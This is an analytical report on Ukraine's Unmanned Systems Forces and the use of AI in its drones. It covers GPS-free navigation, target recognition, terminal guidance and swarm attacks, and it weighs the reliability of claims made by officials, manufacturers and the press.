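# Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and AI in drones: navigation, target recognition and swarms

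## The drone branch, the jamming problem and what "autonomous" means

The Unmanned Systems Forces are the branch of Ukraine's armed forces that fights with uncrewed machines, mostly aerial drones but also boats and ground vehicles. Ukraine created the branch in 2024, during Russia's full-scale invasion, and no other country had one at the time. Ukrainian companies, army units and ministries have been adding software to drones so they can keep flying when Russia jams their radio links, recognise vehicles and people in a camera image, and work in groups. Officials and companies often call the results "autonomous" or "AI drones", terms that cover machines as different as a drone that steadies itself while a pilot flies it and a weapon that would choose whom to attack. Most public information about these machines comes from people who build, command or sell them.

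### The branch and its commanders

President Volodymyr Zelensky began the process with a decree on 6 February 2024. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Create Unmanned Systems Forces*, it only told the government and the General Staff to "explore the issues" of setting up a separate branch. The military presented the new force in Kyiv on 11 June 2024, which Ukraine treats as its founding day. The legal date is less clear. *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from the defence ministry's news agency ArmyInform, says the branch joined the armed forces when Zelensky signed a second decree on 25 June 2024. Centre UA's *Presidential decree #382/2024 of June 25, 2024* says that decree approved a proposal and gave the government a month to send parliament the details. *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, from the Center for Strategic and International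 Studies, a Washington think tank, dates the official establishment to September 2024.

The first commander was Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, until then the deputy commander-in-chief responsible for drones. He held the post for less than a year, amid reported disagreements with Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-Unmanned Systems Forces commander Sukharevskyi to lead Ukraine's Marines, media reports*). On 3 June 2025 Zelensky replaced him with Major Robert Brovdi, call sign "Magyar", who had entered the war as a volunteer and built the drone unit Magyar's Birds. Brovdi was still in command when the Associated Press interviewed him in August 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*).

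The branch had about 3,000 soldiers in June 2024. In 2025 it made up 2.2 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and aimed to reach 5 percent, enough to cover the whole front, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. By June 2026 ArmyInform put it at 3 percent, with eleven combat units. In December 2026 the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said a planned long-range strike command would leave the branch's combat units as they are, though he might add crews for deeper strikes, Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reported.

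Most Ukrainian drones belong to units outside the Unmanned Systems Forces. The navy, the air force, the National Guard and most ground brigades run their own drone units. The Unmanned Systems Forces (2026) say they made a third of the target hits recorded in Delta, Ukraine's military tracking system. That figure covers a "grouping" that has included units from outside the branch since June 2025, among them a border guard unit. A 110th Mechanized Brigade soldier's account of testing an AI targeting system is therefore evidence about a ground brigade's drones, not the branch's.

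### Ministry, accelerator and companies

Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, brings developers and the military together. The defence ministry buys drones, approves new types for service and controls a large store of battlefield data. It opened an AI centre in March 2026. Private developers write most of the software. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, they typically sell it as a module that fits several types of drone, made up of a small chip with the program on it and sometimes a camera. Developers use small AI models trained on small datasets, because cheap chips cannot run large models and the models need frequent retraining as the battlefield changes.

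Mykhailo Fedorov, the politician most closely tied to this effort, no longer runs any of it. He launched the Army of Drones programme in 2022 as minister for digital transformation and became defence minister in January 2026, but Zelensky dismissed him six months later (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). Parliament approved Yevhen Khmara as his successor on 19 August with 312 votes (Lrytas, 2026, *Ukrainos valdžioje*), and Khmara was visiting air defence command posts as minister in late September (Ukrinform, 2026, *Хмара визначив із військовими ППО, як посилити ешелонований захист Києва*). Fedorov has since announced a defence technology company, whose first investors include Alex Karp, the head of the American software firm Palantir, and then an "Army of Robots" initiative (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new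 'Army of Robots' initiative*). Before July 2026 he spoke about military AI as a minister describing his own programme, and he now speaks partly as an investor.

### Why Ukraine wants autonomy

An ordinary FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot flies it by watching video from its camera. The drone sends the video and receives the pilot's commands by radio. Many larger drones also use satellite signals to determine their position. In electronic warfare, a jammer overwhelms these signals with noise or imitates them, and the drone loses contact with its pilot or can no longer determine its position correctly.

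Brovdi explained the method in Ukrinform's *Robert “Magyar” Browdy* (2024), a December interview from when he still led Magyar's Birds. His operators intercept a Russian drone's video feed, see what its pilot sees, and jam the control signal before the drone arrives. Russian units do the same to Ukrainian drones. A pilot can also lose the signal without any jamming when the drone drops low, as it must to hit a target on the ground.

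One remedy for jamming is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and keeps the pilot connected. The other is to have onboard software do some of the pilot's work. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that his organisation was already planning for a front where pilots have no connection to their drones.

The shortage of soldiers is the other motive. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that front-line units were often at 50 to 60 percent of full strength, some as low as 30 percent, and that in some sectors no more than a dozen fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed shared the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with machines, although nobody had written it down as a strategy.

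These motives call for different software. A drone that can finish its attack after losing the link gets around jamming, but each flight still needs a pilot. Using fewer people requires either multi-drone control, in which one operator supervises several drones through one interface, or a swarm, in which the drones share information and divide the work without a person directing each one. Press reports often use "swarm" for both, although drones under multi-drone control can operate without coordinating with each other at all.

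### What the commanders have predicted

At the launch in June 2024, Sukharevskyi compared the new branch to the creation of air forces, The Kyiv Independent reported. The machines on show that day were remotely operated. In September 2024 Brovdi told *The Economist* that Ukraine might stop needing drone pilots in as little as six months, according to Panella's *Ukrainian unit commander predicts drone warfare will be truly unmanned*. The Decoder's *Ukrainian drones could fly autonomously within six months, says drone unit commander* reports that he described hundreds of AI systems in development and testing, which would let drones decide where to fly and how to strike while telling friend from foe.

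Three months later, when Ukrinform reminded him of a similar prediction, he talked mostly about fibre-optic cable, which still requires a pilot. He said drones that recognise targets on their own existed as prototypes and some had been used in combat, but mass use was still to come. Once it came, he expected a strip along the front where AI drones would hit everything within reach, which differs from the idea of drones that tell friend from foe.

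The six months ran out in March 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reported that in September 2026 Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the branch's 429th Brigade, was still warning that without a replacement for the Starlink satellite network "we could lose the effectiveness of a significant number of strike crews". Losing the connection would be much less of a threat to a force whose drones no longer needed remote operators. When discussing AI, Fedorenko stressed its use in sorting battlefield information that people have no time to read.

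Valerii Zaluzhnyi, commander-in-chief until February 2024, set a later date, predicting that by 2027 human involvement would be "fully or partially removed" from controlling drones and from deciding what to attack. Because he said "partially", any drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres would fulfil the forecast about control, so the forecast about deciding what to attack matters more. Others in the same Euromaidan Press article were more cautious. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, expected real combat robots within the next decade, and Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, thought AI's direct effect on the battlefield would stay minimal for Ukraine.

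### From remote control to a weapon that picks its own targets

Whether any of these forecasts has come true depends on which task the software has taken over. The table is ordered from least to most machine control.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | At most keeps the drone steady | Flies it, finds the target, attacks |
| Navigation without GPS | Finds the way by camera images, motion sensors or other signals | Sets the destination and chooses the target |
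| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to the target | Chooses the target before the software takes over |
| Human in the loop | Finds possible targets and proposes an attack | Approves each attack before it happens |
| Human on the loop | Selects targets and attacks | Watches and can stop it |
| Autonomous weapon, unsupervised | Selects targets and attacks | Activates the weapon |

Real systems combine these arrangements. Automatic target recognition, software that finds and labels possible targets in a camera image, can be used in almost any of them. It may only draw a box on a pilot's screen. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, AI mainly steadied the drones and supported their operators, and did not decide on targets. That use of AI belongs near the top of the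 table.

Under the US Defense Department's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more human input. A weapon with a human on the loop seems to fit that definition too, since the person needs to act only to stop it. Terminal guidance does not fit, because a person has already picked the target.

Jamming complicates human control in every arrangement, because supervision needs a working link and the main reason for putting software on board is that the link fails. A pilot who hands a target to terminal guidance and then loses the signal has decided to attack but can no longer call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. If a weapon selected its own targets, a human "on the loop" would be unable to supervise it once the link was lost, unless its designers had made it break off the attack when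 the signal dropped.

"Unmanned" means that no people are aboard the machines, though people may still control them from elsewhere. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. Robots carrying machine guns and munitions cleared mines and fired on the positions with support from the drones, and the surviving machines drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS describes the attack as the first fully unmanned operation. People steered every machine remotely, so it belongs in the table's first row.

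Little had changed for ground robots by September 2026, when Farrell wrote that they are almost never autonomous and that a human operator usually pilots them over Starlink. Farrell added that even after the all-robot assaults, the military did not count ground as taken until soldiers stood on it. This may explain why Fedorov still named a successful assault without infantry as a goal for the following twelve months.

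Ukrainian usage blurs the distinction further. CSIS research from around the start of 2025 found that Ukraine had no definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy, and that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned or for a drone with one automatic function. It is unclear whether Ukraine has adopted a definition since. The Unmanned Systems Forces still use the word loosely. Their anniversary article describes "autonomous" patrol boats that launched an interceptor drone against a Russian Shahed attack drone, but credits the kill to a crew and its lead operator, call sign "Demon".

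### Who supplies the evidence

Interview studies such as the CSIS one cover the widest range of sources. CSIS spoke to dozens of officials and manufacturers and could compare their answers. But manufacturers benefit from describing their products as capable, and if most interviewees want more autonomy, their agreement is weak evidence that the technology works.

Units report from closer to the fighting and often include video, but they also have a stake in their results because the defence ministry awards them points for verified hits. Laichter (2026) reported in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that in December 2026 the ministry raised the reward for downing a jet-powered drone to five times the usual reward for a propeller-driven Shahed. Brovdi told Ukrinform that pilots with poor equipment hide their true numbers because admitting to misses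 could get them sent to the infantry. Such an admission deserves more trust than a success story because the speaker doesn't benefit from it.

Official announcements serve morale, recruitment and fundraising. The branch's anniversary article ends with an invitation to apply, and Brovdi told AP that he could strike seven times more targets in Crimea if allied money came faster. The wording also varies between announcements. In the President of Ukraine's *Unmanned Systems Forces Are a Fundamental Guarantor of Ukraine’s Security* (2026), Zelensky said that more than 356,000 Russian targets had been "struck" in a year, while ArmyInform reported more than 350,000 "destroyed". Brovdi's old unit recorded hits and destroyed targets separately.

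Press investigations can test such claims against footage, documents and people outside the chain of command. But they still depend on the same developers and soldiers for access, and dramatic predictions make better headlines than the technology's current shortcomings. The Euromaidan Press article announces a "ruthless swarm" race. Further down, a drone pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting calls it "still raw, unfinished tech", while the head of Swarmer, which sells swarm software, calls swarming "the current big thing".

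The weakest evidence is an unconfirmed account from a single witness, such as Brovdi's remark in 2024 that target-recognising prototypes had already been used in combat. He was well placed to know, but he gave no unit, model or date and did not say whether a person had approved the attacks.

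## Navigation and target recognition: interview studies and reports from units

Navigation without GPS, target recognition and terminal guidance are separate capabilities, and a drone can have any one of them without the other two. Success with one is therefore not evidence about the others.

### Finding the way without satellites

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can estimate its position from its own motion. Onboard sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the movements since launch, along with the sensors' errors. If the acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the estimated position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

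A camera slows this drift. In visual odometry, the computer compares successive images of the ground and uses the shift between them to calculate how far the drone has moved. The images must contain enough detail to compare. The American manufacturer Skydio, which has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 metres, because the ground had too few distinct features when seen from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. Some drift remains because each estimate builds on the one before.

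A drone can remove the accumulated error in its position estimate by matching its camera image to stored satellite pictures or terrain data. When the software finds the place that fits the view below, it gets a new position that doesn't depend on earlier estimates. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, published in August 2026, says this works by day and night. Changes in how the ground looks, such as snow, can confuse a poorly trained system, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an article based on more than a dozen interviews and online by April 2026. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes map-matching drones for Ukraine, told the outlet that the matching network is only one of some 35 things that have to work together.

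Long-range strike drones depend most on this kind of navigation because they must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. An industry representative told CSIS that some follow planned routes of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing camera images with stored maps. A person still mostly steers the final approach of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly used in up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. By contrast, the pilot of an FPV drone with terminal guidance flies most of the route, and software steers the final approach.

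### Recognising objects

Recognition software runs a neural network on video frames. The network draws boxes around regions that resemble objects in its training pictures and gives each box a label, such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame to follow a vehicle as it moves.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In his demonstration, some vehicles in the foreground scored up to 90 percent and those further back scored lower. These scores are the network's estimates of how well an image fits a category. They can be read as the share of correct answers only if someone has checked them against vehicles of known identity, and they leave out every vehicle the network failed to detect.

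Recognition quickly gets harder with distance, because a vehicle twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. "Jack", who programs AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said detection becomes unreliable once a target is only a few pixels across. Better cameras help, but they are expensive, especially thermal ones, and most of these drones are built to be destroyed.

Choosing an onboard computer involves a similar trade-off. It may have to process 30 or more frames a second on the drone itself, because jamming would cut the connection to a distant server. A more powerful board adds weight and drains the battery, which reduces the drone's range or the explosives it can carry. Developers therefore train a model in a laboratory or data centre and compress it to fit a cheap board. Small models can also be more accurate. The defence ministry's Avengers team, which builds recognition software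 for the Delta system, found that several narrow models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single general one.

Avengers started in 2022 as a group of volunteers labelling footage from roadside cameras. That footage lost much of its value when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, and the team moved on to drone video. The ministry now gives Ukrainian companies access to Avengers Labs, a training platform with five million labelled frames, most of them from Delta. Vetted developers can train models in a protected environment without seeing the sensitive material surrounding the data they select. The team keeps a separate set of test images, including some of tanks in unusual colours, under nets or hidden in bushes.

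More than 100 companies also use the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment with ordinary and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day. The images are mainly of aerial targets, so they are more useful for drones that intercept Shaheds than for drones that search for trucks under trees. Some companies use open-source data instead. CSIS reports that ZIR System used such data to train its recognition software, which labels infantry and tanks as well as civilian cars and minivans.

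The ministry says Avengers detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in Delta's video streams, but it gives no figure for false alarms. An Unmanned Systems Forces officer told Euromaidan Press anonymously that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could find, despite plenty of training footage of Russian tanks in fields. He expected this to improve with time, but said "our training models are not good right now".

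CSIS reached a more favourable conclusion, that recognition software can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but the same study lists both among the main problems for such software. For example, according to Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft after Operation Spiderweb so that the aircraft would no longer match stored images.

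### Holding a target after the link fails

Terminal guidance can work without recognising the target. The pilot marks an object in the image, and the software steers the drone towards it, whether it is a tank or a barn.

The Fourth Law, a company founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes a module of this kind from a camera and a small computer board, which CSIS priced at around $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, a pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck in the video while another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. The drone could continue even if the radio link failed after the pilot flipped the switch.

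The Fourth Law said the module was already in serial production and in use at the front, and described it as the first step in a five-step plan. In early 2025 the module still required a pilot to find the target. The company was working on software that would find targets by itself and was testing automatic bomb release in a laboratory. Navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing were later steps in the plan.

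Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, another guidance system, was among the most widely used. Its makers added a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction when jamming disrupts the link, so the drone can fly through the jammed area. CSIS says this feature alone significantly raises the chance of success. It involves no target recognition, so not all of the improvement can be credited to AI.

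Drones can also lose a target after locking onto it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In February 2024, Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet was. Strike videos are generally weak evidence about automated targeting, because a box around a vehicle doesn't show who or what flew the last few seconds, and the side that made the video has little reason to publish its misses.

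### The CSIS figures

In CSIS interviews published in March 2025, interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed with those figures, but nobody tested them in a controlled trial.

If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and one result doesn't affect the next, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average.

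| Flights | Share that hit, according to CSIS | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV flights | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

At the midpoints, 15 and 75 percent, the average falls from about 6.7 drones to 1.3. CSIS separately reports that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Needing eight or nine drones corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which is within the 10 to 20 percent range. The saving in drones may therefore be the hit-rate claim expressed another way, rather than separate evidence for it.

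CSIS says guidance makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed". That summary fits only the low end of its own figures, which range from 3.5 times (a rise from 20 to 70 percent) to 8 times (a rise from 10 to 80 percent). Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain is only 1.4 to 2.7 times, which fits the study's argument that guidance mostly helps less experienced pilots. Training for the automatic functions takes less than a day on average.

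The percentages also depend on which flights are counted. Terminal guidance starts only when the pilot has brought the drone within sight of a target. If 100 drones take off, 50 are lost on the way and 75 percent of the rest hit their targets, the success rate is 75 percent counted from lock-on but 37.5 percent counted from launch. CSIS does not specify which count its interviewees had in mind. If its lower figure covers all launches and its higher one covers only locked-on drones, the comparison is unfair.

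"Hit" is also loosely defined. Operators told CSIS that the software brings a drone within a "reasonable" radius of its target, so it will probably strike a tank but may not hit the part where the damage would destroy it.

A fair comparison would require sending drones with and without guidance modules against the same kinds of targets, in similar jamming and weather, with equally good pilots. Assigning the modules at random would stop commanders from giving them to their best crews or saving them for the easiest targets. Ukraine's points system already verifies hits, but someone would also have to count every launch, including drones that never got near a target, to calculate a success rate.

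If guidance cut the average from 6.7 drones per hit to 1.3, it would lower the cost of a hit by 60 percent even if it doubled the price of each drone. The armed forces should then have wanted it on nearly all their drones. But in 2024, according to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. Even if all of them arrived, they would equal only about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

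Part of the delay had practical causes. Some drones needed a new digital camera as well as the computer board, and fitting ZIR's kit to a new model could take up to a month. But there were also complaints that the software didn't work well enough.

### Trouble at the front in 2025

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had used AI drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres.

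That contradicts much of what CSIS reported. It gave an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. In its case studies, CSIS also credited VGI-9 with hitting targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and ZIR's system with about 64. Cameras may explain some of the gap, since a good digital camera keeps more detail at a distance than the cheap analogue ones on many FPV drones, and target size matters too. A top speed shows that a hit at that speed is possible, but not how often the software manages it.

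The manufacturer's account is one person's experience. The CSIS interviews covered far more people, though many of them were selling these systems. The Institute's finding about scale is consistent with the purchase figures. Its report does not rule out that the best modules worked as promised for the units that had them.

### Use in 2026

Guidance and recognition have spread since then, though published figures don't measure how far. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported in November 2024 that Ukraine was using dozens of AI-aided systems on a small proportion of its drones. LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported that the ministry put the number at more than 70 in August 2026. More than 200 companies were making AI drones, and the state's online marketplace for military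 units offered 46 AI products. These totals count products and firms, so a system used on 50 drones counts the same as one used on 50,000. The number of systems may also have grown little, since "dozens" in 2024 could already have meant nearly 70.

The ministry wants all drones at the front to have computer vision and AI, which implies that many still lack them. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that both armies had the capability but "currently it's not widely employed". He expected adoption to grow over the next 18 months, until well into 2027.

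Equipping every drone with AI would not make them all autonomous. LB.ua's article on the ministry's AI centre, *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026, roughly "The question is not how to reach 100 percent autonomy"), reports that the centre describes its approach as keeping a human in the loop. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace an operator.

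The most prominent quotation in Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), published by Radio Svoboda in October 2026, describes AI helping a person recognise targets, which is more modest than the headline suggests. The speaker is delighted that AI can pick out a target from a kilometre away, the distance CSIS gave as the combat average, and put a square on it when a person might not see it at all. One speaker's enthusiasm is encouraging, but it isn't evidence of how many units have the software or how often it marks the wrong thing.

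### The cable as a rival answer

Many units have dealt with jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable and so have no radio link to jam. Developers could build them without waiting for machine vision to mature. Russian forces began causing serious problems with such drones in mid-2024, and by June 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production. The Institute for the Study of War considers the technology unsophisticated, since wire-guided weapons are decades old, but says its simplicity made it easy to scale.

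*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The share may differ in the rest of the military, but it shows that a large Ukrainian force relies mainly on cables more than two years after developers began promoting machine vision as the way around jamming. Fibre-optic drones may also carry recognition software, but they don't need terminal guidance to keep working without a radio signal.

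An intact cable also lets the pilot call off an attack until the last moment, but it doesn't reduce the shortage of pilots. The manufacturer 3DTech has shown Hydra, a system for controlling a group of fibre-optic drones, which might ease that shortage. In RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026), 3DTech's chief executive, Oleksii Zhulinskyi, discussed the firm's lack of staff and dependence on imported components.

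The cable also makes it harder to credit AI with recent improvements. Ukrinform reported in November 2026 that the National Guard's drones were hitting targets twice as often as before and destroying them more than four times as often. Its headline, "Three minutes per target", suggests that these are rates over time, which would rise if the Guard flew more drones. Better pilots or the move to fibre could also have raised them.

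## Groups of drones: press investigations and ministry accounts

A drone that can navigate by itself and follow a target usually still needs its own pilot. According to a guest commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, this limits how many cheap drones an army can use. Ukraine needs fewer people per drone than most armies, but it still mostly assigns one operator to each.

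Swarms and multi-drone control could both loosen that limit. Readers can tell them apart by asking which decisions software now makes instead of people, and which of those the drones make jointly by exchanging data.

### What a swarm needs

Serhii Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group of drones in which every member has information about all the others and can make decisions without a leader, so no single loss stops the group. Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that makes software for coordinating drones, gave this definition to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. By this definition, large numbers alone do not make a swarm, although people often use the word for large raids. In one night in September 2025, for example, Russia launched 502 Shahed and decoy drones at Ukraine, according to the air force figures in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's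 *Day 1,288*.

To work this way, the drones have to share data such as their positions and remaining battery power, and follow a rule for dividing the work. If every drone applies the same rule to the same data, they all reach the same division and nobody has to assign tasks. When a drone crashes or runs low on power, the others apply the rule again without it. If a message goes missing, the drones' data may no longer match, and two drones may attack the same spot or each may leave it to the other.

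Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, noted that such a group could be harder to jam because its members communicate over short distances. In open air, a radio signal that travels 100 metres arrives about 10,000 times stronger than one of equal power that travels 10 kilometres, so a jammer needs far more power to drown it out. The group also needs less contact with its operator, though any video for the operator still has to travel the longer distance.

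### The Wall Street Journal's report on Swarmer

The best-known evidence of Ukrainian swarms in combat is The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, published on 2 September 2025. It cited Swarmer and an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer in reporting that Ukraine had been carrying out swarm attacks for much of the previous year. Ukraine Crisis Media Center published long extracts.

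The officer said that in a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them an area to search and the command to engage. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones determine which one will drop its bombs and when. The bombers are large quadcopters that can each carry 25 small bombs. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on the Journal's report, adds that the timing depends on each bomber's distance from the target, its battery and its remaining munitions. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

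Three people run the mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine without the software, which therefore cuts the crew from three people per drone to one. That count may leave out the people who prepare and repair the drones. Automation can add to their work, as Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis Brigade warned in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. He said that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots, for example, takes more people.

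Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software around September 2024 to lay mines, and later used it to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer's unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. He said other units had flown as many as eight together. Kupriienko said Swarmer had tested the software with up to 25 drones. The company was preparing a test with more than 100.

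The officer also said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. This problem grows faster than the group, because *n* drones form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Drones in the group | What Swarmer or the officer reported | Pairs of drones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual number in combat | 3 |
| 8 | Most in combat | 28 |
| 25 | Most in tests by September 2025 | 300 |
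| 100 | Approximate size of the planned test | 4,950 |
| 690 | Most the software is designed to manage | 237,705 |

One broadcast can reach every drone in range, so a group doesn't need a separate transmission for every pair. But drones that share a channel have to take turns, and in a group of 25 each gets at most a twenty-fifth of the airtime. Sending updates less often would reduce traffic, but every drone would then have older data. Kupriienko says a swarm of 690 would be split into smaller groups by task, which should also reduce traffic.

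Swarm software also makes each drone more expensive, which matters to an army that loses so many. Andrii Chulyk, who heads the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, estimated that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night-vision FPV drone with terminal guidance costs about $700. The swarm drone would have to do the work of three or four piloted ones to justify its hardware cost alone. Sine says one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, but that is a best-case figure from a company that sells autonomy modules.

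### Who chose the target?

The published accounts of the trench attack differ on the most important decision. In the Journal's wording, the operator gives the drones a search area "and the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator orders the attack only after the scout has found an enemy position, which would keep a human in the loop. It could also mean that the operator orders the drones at the start to attack whatever the scout finds. That would come close to an autonomous weapon system, since the software would pick the target.

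Cherevko writes that the operator commands the drones to attack once they have located the target, and that the drones then take over and identify it, which suggests the standing order. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, however, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort the mission. Swarmer also said that a human ultimately decides whether to strike. The version with a human in the loop is more detailed and so somewhat more likely, although Swarmer has an obvious interest in it.

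Even in that version, software makes several decisions that people would normally make. The drones exchange data to determine which one attacks first, something three pilots would otherwise have to agree on. This is the part of the mission that justifies the term "swarm". Software also determines when a target has been destroyed and the attack can stop. The operator can overrule it, but can reportedly transmit to the drones only once a minute, so an order to abort might be delayed by almost a minute while the bombers continued their attack.

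### Routine use or small experiments

The Journal cited analysts who called these attacks the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* notes that the United States had already tested more than 100 very small drones together in 2016 and that Israel reported a swarm strike in Gaza in 2021. The Ukrainian attacks were new because one unit kept using swarms, about twice a week if its 100 uses were spread over a year. The analysts' claim covers only known use, since armies may keep such attacks secret, as Ukraine had.

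Zak Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, said swarms had until then been "more prophecy than reality". Bob Tollast of RUSI said many people would not call three to eight drones a full swarm, a term that could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting on their own, but he thought even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive. Both were judging the importance of the attacks. The account of the attacks themselves comes from the officer and the company. The officer was willing to discuss the overloaded network, which makes him more credible than a customer who offered only praise.

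Six months earlier, CSIS had written that swarming was still "in a stage of small-scale experiments". It said nobody had yet developed fully realised swarms, in which drones communicate, decide and adapt together, and that doing so would take substantial advances in algorithms and communications.

The accounts differ little on the size of the groups, since three drones are a small group. They differ more on how established the practice was. By the officer's timeline, Ukrainian units were already using Swarmer's software when CSIS published its study in March 2025. But the attacks were not yet public, and CSIS may not have heard of them, or may have counted a few units with three drones each as experiments.

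The remaining disagreement is about what the drones can do. CSIS's description of a full swarm sets no minimum number of drones, and Kupriienko claims that his already do everything in it: "They work together, they adapt." The evidence is weakest for adapting, since his example for the Journal was a drone running out of battery, which is easy to plan for. The officer's standard mission also has only one scout. If Russian fire brought it down, the bombers could replace it only if they carried suitable cameras and software. A group of three specialised drones may therefore have the single point of failure that Kupriienko's definition rules out.

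### Swarmer in 2026

Swarmer's own figures are much higher. The company reported more than 10,000 missions in 2024, according to SAN, and over 82,000 by October 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). It would take about 800 units as active as the officer's to reach 82,000, so the total probably includes a great many flights in which the drones did not act as a swarm, such as single drones using part of the software.

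Swarmer's public count of combat missions has also stopped rising. Before its March 2026 listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange, the company told investors it had data from more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. In its third-quarter results that November, Swarmer (2026) still gave the number as more than 100,000. At the average pace up to October 2025, about 4,500 missions a month, the total would have passed 140,000. "More than 100,000" would still be true, but a listed company has a strong reason to publish a higher number if it has one.

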